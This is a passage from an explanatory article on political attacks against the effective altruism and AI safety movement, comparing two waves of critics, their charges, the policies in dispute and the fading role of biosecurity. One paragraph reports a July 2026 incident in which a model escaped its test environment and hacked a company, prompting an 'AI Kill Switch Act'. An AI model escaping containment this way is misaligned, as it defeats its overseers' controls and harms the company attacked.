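| Main targets | Open Philanthropy, Horizon, RAND | Dario Amodei and Anthropic, the movement as a whole, Horizon and CSET |
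| Central charge | A donor's money shaped staffing, research and rules | The movement spreads fear to slow AI down, which helps China |
| Policies in dispute | Licensing, model reporting, limits on open-weight models | Chip exports, the pace of development, regulation in general |
| Place of biology | Central to the dispute over evidence | Marginal |
| Usual reply | No donor told us what to conclude | The movement is broader than its critics think |

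The tone changed less than the table might suggest. As early as December 2023, *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quoted the view that the movement had become "a cult obsessed with the coming AI doomsday". The big difference was who held power. The first critics attacked people who had influence with the Biden administration, whereas in 2026 the administration itself was making the attacks, and Amodei, a private citizen, couldn't get a meeting.

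Critics in the second wave were also less interested in evidence. Deborah Raji and the anonymous biosecurity researchers had doubted that chatbots added much to what was already on the internet, which researchers could test and did. The later accusation that the movement preferred shrimp to families was much harder to test.

Biological weapons had almost disappeared from the charges. The omission is odd, because Singer's essay included bioterrorism among the catastrophes that the movement wants to prevent. But he thought the fear of superintelligent AI had provoked the administration, and officials' comments about robots taking over, the race with China and the stock market support his view.

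One explanation is that supporters of regulation had found a more vivid example than a hypothetical novice in a laboratory, and their opponents responded to that example. In 2024 Representative Ted Lieu had wanted to know which specific danger a law on AI would prevent. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and said the danger was "no longer theoretical", according to The Stanford Review. He meant a model that escaped its test environment and hacked a company.

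Biology was also an awkward subject for the administration to attack, because Sacks had put his name to a plan that took the risk seriously. In November 2026, the Trump White House tightened synthesis screening, as effective altruists had requested for years, while Trump's allies were still calling effective altruism a cult.
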